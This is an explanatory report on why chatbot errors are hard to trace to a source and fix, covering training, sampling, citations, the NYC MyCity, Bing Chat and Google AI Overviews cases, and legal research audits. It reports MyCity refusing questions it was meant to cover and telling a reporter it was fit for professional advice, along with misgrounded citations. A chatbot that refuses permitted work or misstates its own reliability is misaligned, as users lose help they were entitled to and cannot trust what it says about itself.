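# Why a chatbot's wrong answer is hard to trace to a source and hard to correct in place

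## How a chatbot produces an answer, and where a correction could be made

Companies and public bodies use chatbots, programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary language, to explain their rules to customers and residents. Most now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. These models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. When a false statement concerns the law, as with the chatbot New York City set up for business owners, anyone can look up the correct rule. The organisation running the chatbot may still be unable to name the document behind the error or to change that statement alone. Both difficulties come largely from how these systems produce text.

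Suppose a town used to require 30 days' notice to end a lease but now requires 60. If a tenant gives notice on 1 March, the lease ends on 30 April instead of 31 March. The town's chatbot still gives the notice period as 30 days.

### From text to weights

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would get a higher probability next time. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that minimise

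L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the training text. A token to which the model gave a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, and one with a probability near 0 adds a lot. No term in the formula stands for truth, for the date of a document or for its publisher. Unless the developer filters or reweights the data, an old leaflet about leases counts in the same way as the ordinance that replaced it.

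This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers. Developers then refine the model with smaller data sets and with feedback on its answers. Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed. If a tenant types "that's wrong, it's 60 days now", the correction is added only to that conversation, and the model uses the same weights to answer the next tenant.

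A model's knowledge therefore becomes outdated. A Microsoft help page described an early example. In August 2023, the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 still ended in September 2021, so it was expected to answer GPT-3 when asked about OpenAI's latest model. Developers rarely repeat pre-training to fix outdated facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two cheaper methods: training the existing weights further and connecting the model to external databases of recent facts.

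### From weights to an answer

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. This choice, called sampling, usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of hallucinations about the law, explains that a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the candidate tokens.

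In the lease example, with made-up numbers, the model might follow "the notice period is" with "30" at a probability of 70%, "60" at 25% and "90" at 5%. Sampling from these probabilities would give one tenant in four the right answer, "60". A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, "30" rises to about 88% and "60" falls to about 11%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every tenant gets the wrong answer. Lowering the temperature makes a chatbot more consistent, but this doesn't help if its most probable answer is false. The experiments in *Large Legal Fictions* generally ran at temperature zero, and the models still hallucinated.

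Even at temperature zero, commercial systems do not always give the same answer to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. With replacement routines that keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system ran slower (42 seconds against 26 in one test).

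Queens is in New York City, so nobody was misled there, but legal conclusions can flip too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented and asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These were deliberately close cases, and a legal expert who reviewed conflicting pairs found no unsound analysis in them, so the rates are weak evidence about a rule that a clerk can look up. They do matter for checking a repair. In the lease example, an unchanged chatbot would still answer "60" a quarter of the time on a single re-test, but three times in a row in fewer than 2% of attempts.

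### Why a database is different

If the town had kept its rules in a database, the notice period would be in a particular row and column, and another field could name the ordinance and its date. A clerk with permission would change 30 to 60, and every later query would return 60.

A model's weights have no such layout. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and patterns of language as spread together over billions of numbers, which makes a specific fact hard to inspect, verify or update. *KARLA* (2026) gives much the same account. Both papers propose an alternative design, which is a reason to stress the weakness of the usual one, but there is little dispute about the basic description. It is still unclear how far special methods can get around this difficulty.

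Alternative designs restore some of what the database had. In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model emits a marker whenever it needs to state a fact. The system then uses the model's internal state at that point as a search query, fetches one snippet from an external store and copies it into the text. Training leaves the fact tokens out of the sum above, so it doesn't reward the model for memorising them. The store made from Wikipedia holds about 240 million entries, each with a pointer to its source document, and an editor can change an entry without retraining the model. So facts and language are entangled because of how developers usually train models, and they could train them differently. However, the *Co-LMLM* models are tiny, with 135 million and 360 million weights. Feldman and colleagues also point out that an ordinary chatbot that searches documents still keeps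 its factual knowledge in its weights as well.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The weights are only one part of what a member of the public uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Responsibility is similarly divided. Here, "developer" means the company that trains the model, "vendor" the company that hosts it or sells the chatbot software, and "operator" the body that offers the chatbot to the public. One company can fill two or all three of these roles.

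| Part | Who usually controls it | What a change alters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Potentially any answer, in every product that uses those weights |
| Operator's instructions: text that precedes each conversation | Operator or vendor, subject to the developer's own instructions | Any answer in that one chatbot, as far as the model follows the text |
| Retrieved documents: text that a search adds to the input | Operator for its own pages, vendor for the search software | Answers to questions for which the search finds the changed document |
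| Output filter: a rule outside the model that blocks or replaces text | Vendor, with settings for the operator | Whether an answer appears; the weights still favour the same one |
| Disclaimer | Operator | What the reader expects; no answer changes |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client's developers add safeguards and specific knowledge. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning accountability in such systems, adds regulators and internal reviewers and concludes that no party has a complete view of the system's behaviour. A town that runs a chatbot typically sees less of that behaviour than the other parties do.

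The town can write instructions for the chatbot. *Position is Power* (2025) describes instructions as a hierarchy in which the developer's text takes precedence over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a similar ranking for the company's models. The town could add the sentence "The notice period for ending a lease is 60 days." This would make "60" a much more probable continuation without changing the model's weights. The method takes little work and can be undone, and it may well be enough for one rule. A town with several thousand rules would first have to find out which ones the chatbot gets wrong.

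Retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, automates this step by searching a collection of documents for each question and adding the results to the model's input. This is the only situation in which an error may be traceable to a specific document. If the search fetched an outdated leaflet from the town's website, and the system logged what it fetched, a clerk can find the leaflet and delete it, though the wrong number may remain in the model's weights.

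Filters are poorly suited to this kind of error. Microsoft's system for its hosted models passes both the question and the answer through separate classification models that look for categories of harmful content, and a wrong notice period fits none of those categories. Customers can adjust the severity thresholds, although Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* required approval for turning the filters off. An operator could instead block the phrase "30 days", but that would suppress correct answers about other rules and let through the same error in different words, such as "your lease ends on 31 March".

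### Three things that people call the source

An official who asks for the source of a wrong answer could mean one of three things. The citation is the link that the chatbot displays beside its claim. A supporting source is a document whose contents back up the claim. The causal source is the text, in the training data or the retrieved documents, that led the model to produce the claim.

The cited source, the supporting source and the causal source can all be different. Suppose the chatbot answers 30 days and links to the town's housing page, which gives the new figure of 60. The answer is misgrounded, meaning that its citation does not support it. A leaflet in the town archive does give 30 days, so it is a supporting source, but perhaps nobody ever put it online and no model has trained on it. If so, deleting the leaflet would not change the answer. The causal source might be a hundred web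 pages, some of them about other towns where 30 days is the rule.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, formalise the distinction between the last two, which they call corroborative and contributive attribution. Both assign a score v(z, s) to a statement z and a document s, and count s as a source when the score passes a threshold. The corroborative score measures whether s supports z, while the contributive score measures how much s influenced the model in producing z. They argue that legal work needs both, because lawyers must check a generated document against local law, using texts that need not be in the training data, and must also know which training documents the model borrowed from. Checking a false statement against outside documents shows that it is false but offers little help in correcting the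 model.

Even when a cited passage supports a claim, the chatbot may not have used it to produce that claim. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer into another of the passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the passage with the planted words. On a set based on general web pages, about 3% did.

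These figures come from a small model, and they measure how often a few copied words can move a citation, which is only indirect evidence about citations in normal use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger model and reported a figure of up to 57%. Part of the gap may come from counting, since the earlier test included only answers in which the planted words reappeared. The lower range seems safer to rely on. Neither result helps a reader judge a particular citation, because a model can produce identical text whether it used the document or relied on its training (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026).

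### Two senses of "black box"

People often explain all this by calling the model a black box, which can mean two things. The first is that access to the model is limited. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to send questions and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal computations, and outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and internal test results. An operator that rents a model over the internet normally has only black-box access. Even white-box access would not be enough to trace the lease error, because it typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

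The second sense applies to the developer as well. Someone who has every weight on a disk still cannot open the file and find the statement "the notice period is 30 days". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in that field mostly study activations, the temporary numbers a model produces while processing text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) contrasts this with reading a program, since the established methods need a running model or access to its internal states and cannot work from a listing of the weights alone.

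This second kind of opacity is no longer total. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns activations into an English description and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The method helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. That habit was conspicuous, however, and the researchers had both the weights and the data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic reads them for recurring themes and does not rely on single claims, which limits the method's use for tracing a detail such as a notice period.

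### What a full correction has to achieve

Replacing one number looks like a small job, and for the exact question that exposed the error it can be. The aim that *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) set for an early editing method was more demanding: to modify one fact without affecting the rest of what the model had learned. The method also used paraphrases in training, so that the change would carry over to other wordings. For the lease, a full correction has to pass at least these tests:

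- **Rephrasings.** "How much warning do I owe my landlord?" and "Can I be out in a month?" must both get answers that reflect the 60-day rule, though neither contains the words "notice period".
- **Consequences.** A tenant who gave notice on 1 March and asks when the lease ends must get 30 April. A chatbot can output "60 days" correctly and still give 31 March.
- **Other towns.** If the next town still requires 30 days, the answer for that town must remain 30.

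The first and last of these conflict. A change broad enough to cover every way of asking the question is more likely to also alter what the chatbot says about the next town's rule, but a narrower change may not work for a tenant who never uses the word "notice". Because of sampling, a tester also has to ask each question several times before a correct answer is good evidence that the change worked.

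## Case reports: wrong answers that outlasted the press coverage

Members of the public rarely ask a chatbot the same question both before and after a correction. Journalists and researchers came close to doing so in three cases, involving a city government, Microsoft and Google. In each case, the organisation behind the system knew about specific wrong or misleading answers and promised improvements, and somebody then questioned the system again.

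### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced a chatbot to answer questions about starting and running a business in New York. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". That wording suggests the chatbot used retrieval, but the city published little about how it worked.

*NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, published by The Markup on 29 March 2024, was the first report of serious errors in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot told reporters that employers could take workers' tips, that a restaurant could refuse cash and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong. Employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage but cannot take them. City law requires businesses to accept cash, and it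 forbids landlords to turn tenants away because of the source of their income, with an exception for some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. Rosalind Black, a housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot herself. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and could charge any rent.

Outdated training data is a poor explanation for these answers, because none of the rules was new. The city council passed the cash law in 2020, and the voucher rule has applied since 2008. Text about places where landlords may refuse vouchers could have influenced the chatbot more than text about the local rule, as in the lease example, but nobody outside the project could check that.

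The voucher answer was also unstable. One reporter at The Markup once got the correct answer, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. When the business news site Quartz asked it after the report came out, the chatbot answered correctly. This could have happened by chance, without a repair. If the chatbot gave the right answer one time in ten, ten people in a row would all get the wrong answer about 35% of the time, and an eleventh or twelfth person might well get the right one. When Quartz asked about tips, it got much the same wrong answer as The Markup.

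According to Quartz, the chatbot answered the tips question with "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips" and cited the city's Payroll and Tip Reporting information. The citation was on the right topic but the conclusion was false, so the answer was misgrounded. A clerk who checked the cited page for the error would probably have found nothing to correct. The link also doesn't show that the model used the page. Many other answers had no link, although the site suggested that users verify answers by following the links.

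Adams told a press conference on 2 April that he had given the whole story to his staff and asked them to fix the problems. By then, the city had put a stronger warning on the chatbot's page, calling it "a beta product" and telling visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* describes a re-test that day, in which a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice and it answered yes. The warning would have affected the answers only if someone had also put it into the model's input. The reply suggests that nobody had, or that the model did not follow it.

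Someone seemed to be working on the system. A tenants' lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and got a flat no. The Markup asked twice in the same words and got two very different replies, one of which included a statement the reporters had not seen before, that the chatbot was "not a lawyer".

*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported new errors. In tests by the Associated Press on 3 April, the chatbot wrongly indicated that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that businesses did not have to compost. A Microsoft spokesperson told the agency that the company was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". The tests used new questions, so they show how widespread the errors were but not whether the city had corrected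 the answers in the first report.

More than a year later, the city's auditors tested the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covers MyCity, the online portal that included the chatbot. The auditors tried questions from press reports as well as ordinary questions about city procedures. Their published examples show refusals and inconsistency more than false statements of law. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer.

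The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers after the first coverage but also appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. That limit may well have prevented some bad answers, but the chatbot also refused questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, all of which it was supposed to cover. In one of the city's own reviews of 48 questions that should have received a response, the chatbot failed to answer 23 about government services and programs.

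The city's technology office disputed the auditors' findings and claimed that weekly accuracy was consistently over 95%. The New York City Comptroller objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions gave rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's report for that month listed no inconsistent responses, but the auditors found one by repeating a question. Both sets of percentages rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate, so even the lower range may be too high.

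Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, gave cost as a reason for ending the chatbot. At a press conference on 28 January 2026, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars, as quoted in VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February.

The chatbot therefore lasted 22 months after the first report, but it is less clear that the tips answer did. The auditors' examples show that the chatbot was still unreliable in 2025, but a chatbot can stay unreliable even as its operator fixes individual answers.

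### Bing Chat and three elections

An error rate measured over many questions depends less on chance than the result of asking one question twice. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, measured such a rate for Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot. Bing Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with results retrieved through Microsoft's search engine, and its answers included links.

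AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes how the two groups tested Bing Chat on that October's elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. With help from political scientists and local journalists, they wrote 3,515 prompts about how to vote, the candidates, the polls and the parties' positions. Between 21 August and 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss or German internet addresses sent prompts to Bing Chat and saved the replies. Microsoft's defences against automated access interrupted the work so often that the groups could use only 867 of the prompts, from which they collected 5,759 question-and-answer pairs. According to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*, local experts then coded over 1,000 prompts for information quality.

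One third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. The chatbot evaded the question about 40% of the time. The error rate did not fall as the elections approached, although more information was probably appearing online. The chatbot often attributed false statements to news outlets that had reported the matter correctly. Those outlets had no error to fix, and the false statements must have arisen somewhere between the search and the finished answer.

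The groups told Microsoft about some of the errors, and the company announced that it would address them. A month later, the groups took another sample. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections* (2023) reports that "little had changed" in the quality of the information. This is the closest of the three cases to a proper re-test, because the same investigators returned to the same system after reporting errors and waiting. Even so, such a comparison detects only large changes unless the samples are big. In a sample of 100 answers, a true error rate of one in three would usually produce a measured rate between 24% and 43%.

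Microsoft also recommended a stricter setting, called "Precise", for sensitive topics. The groups had tested the default, "Balanced", because most people would be using it, and it was still the default when they published their report in December. The study therefore does not show whether the stricter setting would have helped. Microsoft left the choice to users, few of whom would have known there was a reason to switch.

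The two groups concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem, but their method could not show which. A month is a short time to retrain a large model, but it is probably long enough to change the chatbot's instructions, its search settings or a default. The error rate comes from a 2023 product and is weak evidence about current systems.

### Google's summaries of liver tests

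Google reacted faster in January 2026, but with a cruder measure. Its AI Overviews are generated summaries shown above the ordinary search results. The Guardian had found that the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" gave figures without explaining that normal values depend on factors such as a patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Experts warned that seriously ill people could wrongly believe their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

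Google then stopped showing a summary for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced an AI Overview, and that Google told the Guardian it was reviewing these new examples.

Several hours after the Guardian's article appeared, searches for the variants no longer returned a summary, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* credits this check to the technology site TechCrunch. Reports that rely only on the Guardian's tests, such as Android Authority's, therefore make the removal look narrower than it became. Google had probably extended the removal,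 though it would not comment on individual cases. The burst of news may also have changed the results, because the top result for some of these searches was now the Guardian's article about the removal.

As far as outsiders could see, Google had removed the summary from the page and left the model as it was, which works like the output filter described earlier. Users could still put the same question to AI Mode, a separate feature of Google's search that also generates answers. The case shows that a company can suppress an answer within hours or days, even for several rewordings of the question, but it doesn't show that anyone corrected it.

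Google also disputed that there was much to correct. A spokesperson quoted in The Independent said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and often found the information "not inaccurate" and in line with reputable websites. Google and its critics may both be right, because a table of normal values can match a reputable medical page and still mislead a patient to whom those values don't apply. Such an answer would pass a check of its citations. It has no single wrong number to replace and needs a warning about context instead. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes a plainer error from the Guardian's investigation, which was advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food. Doctors often recommend the opposite.

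Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removal but called it "nit-picking a single search result" that left the wider problem with health summaries in place. Google kept the summaries on cancer and mental health that the Guardian had asked about, saying they linked to reputable sources. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026), apparently the same charity under a new name, joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information.

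### Why an error might survive a complaint

At least five explanations are plausible. Each predicts a different pattern when someone asks again.

| Explanation | What a re-test should find | MyCity | Bing Chat | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | The same false statement keeps returning | Possible | Possible | No evidence |
| The fix covers only one wording | The reported question is fixed, but rewordings fail | Weak support | No evidence | Supported, briefly |
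| Sampling | The same question gets both right and wrong answers | Strong support | Some support | No evidence |
| The operator does not control the model | The operator changes warnings and scope, but errors continue | Supported | Weak support | Does not apply |
| Weak incentives | Action follows publicity or cost | Supported | Possible | Mixed |

Fixed weights are the hardest of these to confirm from outside. They explain why a complaint has no effect by itself. But MyCity and Bing Chat presumably also depended on instructions and search settings that someone could have changed without touching the weights, so fixed weights alone don't explain why nobody worked around an error that lasted for months.

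The best evidence for a fix tied to one wording comes from Google, which for a short period had removed the summary for one phrase but not for its variants. New York's auditors found that small changes of wording also affected MyCity. The chatbot gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but a detailed one when they moved "kid" to the end, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed its responses. A fix for a single wording would not work on a chatbot this sensitive, but there is no evidence that the city attempted one.

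Sampling is the best-supported explanation. City officials gave a version of this explanation when they told the auditors that output from a "generative AI" may not always be consistent. The city was also updating the chatbot's data, which could change an answer between two attempts.

The operators had different degrees of control over their systems. New York rented its technology from Microsoft and built the chatbot with a contractor's help. The changes outsiders could see were ones an operator could make, mainly to the warning and the range of permitted questions. Microsoft had much more control over Bing Chat because it ran the search engine and chose the default setting, although OpenAI had trained the model. Google controls every part of AI Overviews, but it hid the answer when it could have rewritten it. Control may be necessary for a precise correction, but it evidently doesn't guarantee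 one. Los Angeles avoided the difficulty by choosing a different technology. Its chief information officer told the Associated Press that the city's chatbots use closely curated content and do not rely on large language models.

Adams's defence of the chatbot suggests that the incentives to correct errors were weak. He argued that new technology develops by letting the public find its faults, and officials later told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The errors brought the city mainly bad publicity, while any business that followed the advice risked a fine or a lawsuit. Google acted quickly on searches that a national newspaper had named but left similar features in place elsewhere. The incentives may be changing, since a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews in June 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI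 Overview answers*).

Wrong answers may also persist because the operator never hears about most of them, as the MyCity case suggests. In July and August 2025, users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, about one for every 31 questions. Fifty of the 70 were negative. The technology office instead counted negative ratings as a share of all responses, about 2%, but that treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure measures how many answers were false. A shop owner who asks about tips because he doesn't know the rule is unlikely to notice a wrong answer, let alone report it.

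### What outsiders cannot see

Several failures could have produced the tips answer. The search may have fetched a page that did not address the question, or the model may have misread the right page. The model may have answered from its weights instead of the page. An instruction from the operator may have nudged it toward agreeable replies. Any of these could produce the same sentence with the same link, but they need different fixes. For example, adding a page helps only with the first, and rewriting the instructions helps mainly with the last.

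Someone with access to the system could tell some of these possibilities apart by checking which page the search had fetched, then running the question again with that page removed or replaced. Reporters could do neither. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role in building the chatbot. The city stated on its page that staff would review questions to improve the answers but would otherwise delete data within 30 days. If the deleted data included the record of what the search fetched, even the operator could not trace an answer that someone complained about two months later.

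Case reports are also a skewed sample of errors. An operator that corrects an answer the day after a complaint gives reporters little to write about. If operators quietly fixed 95 of every 100 errors reported to them, the other five could still supply a steady run of news stories. The Markup did return to MyCity and note that some answers had improved, but it gave this half a sentence in an article about the chatbot's removal. We therefore cannot estimate from these three cases how often corrections work. That would require a full record of complaints and the changes made in response, which only the operators and their vendors could keep.

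## Audits: does the cited source support the answer?

Audits avoid much of this bias. Auditors choose their questions in advance and check every answer, including the correct ones, so they can report how often a system fails. Most chatbot audits check whether the cited source supports the answer. In law, finding the right number on a page about the right topic isn't enough to show that it does.

### What counts as support in law

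Suppose someone has lost a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, and it would be the right place to start in a case against a private company. But the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong.

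Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, use this example to define legal warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant only if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal force that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, is not binding law. In the lease example, a claim lacks warrant if the answer cites the next town's ordinance, which covers a different jurisdiction, or the town's own repealed ordinance, which is no longer current.

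The appeal answer would pass many ordinary checks. A link checker would find the rule, and a program that compared the answer with the rule would find "30 days" in both. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scheme on 18 answers to six questions, and their pilot shows that an answer can pass one check and fail another. Because they wrote the answers themselves, the pilot doesn't measure how often deployed chatbots produce such answers.

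Real filings contain the same kind of error. In a Pennsylvania defamation case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must demonstrate the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision exists, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that it contains nothing about identifying the speaker's defamatory words in a complaint. Searching for the case name would not have exposed the error, which could be found only by reading the decision.

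### Legal research tools that use retrieval

The best-known audit of this kind is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025). In 2024, they tested three tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. Each tool retrieves documents from its company's own legal database. For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 without any documents.

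The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not keep only the questions that produced bad answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

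The researchers first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then coded the correct answers as grounded if valid references supported the key statements, ungrounded if references were missing, and misgrounded if the references given did not support them. They used these codes to sort the answers into three categories: accurate (correct and grounded), incomplete (a refusal or ungrounded) and hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded). A true statement that cites the wrong case therefore counts as a hallucination.

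The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the other two. In the table below, figures marked "about" are inferred from these statements or calculated by subtraction.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
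| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | over 60% | about 17% | over 40% |

The last column changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI if you count hallucinations per question, but it gave incomplete answers to most questions. Its full answers with citations were about as likely to be false or misgrounded as those from Westlaw's tool. New York's dispute with its auditors over MyCity was also about which denominator to use, and the same question applies to any published error rate.

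With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates are a less certain guide to daily practice, because almost half of the questions concerned shifting law or contained a false premise, and lawyers may ask such questions less often.

The vendors had made much stronger claims. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Part of the disagreement is over what "hallucination" means. Magesh and colleagues note that one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for made-up cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, a tool could hallucinate almost never and still mislead a lawyer on a third of the questions. The LexisNexis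 claim was true in the sense that its links led to real documents.

Two answers from Lexis+ AI show that an answer can cite a real document and still be wrong. The researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. When asked about the constitutional test for abortion restrictions, the tool described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and which no court has overturned.

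The second error is unusually easy to trace, at least provisionally, because the linked opinion contains the outdated rule and may well have caused the error. But the operator could not correct or remove the opinion, because courts don't rewrite old opinions when a case they discuss is overruled, and lawyers still need to find *Reynolds* for other purposes. A repair would have to label the passage as outdated or make the system check the status of every case an opinion mentions.

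These figures describe products from 2024, and the vendors have had two years to improve them. The problem has not disappeared, however. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A single admission doesn't show how common the problem is now.

### Invented cases across generations of ChatGPT

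Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users. The requests called for the kinds of documents in which courts had found invented cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

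The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase over the rate for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (p = 0.001). All these rates are minimums because a citation like the one to *Blackwell v. Eskin* would have counted as correct.

Why the rate rose again is unclear. Newer models write more citations per document and rely less on famous cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, and for GPT-4o this figure dropped as low as 105. The models were probably trained on less text about obscure cases, which may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate. OpenAI changed many things between these models, and comparing only their outputs cannot separate the effects.

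Whatever causes the errors, a document with more citations is more likely to contain an invented case. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would contain at least one invented case 13% of the time at GPT-4o's best rate and 53% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would make both figures somewhat lower.

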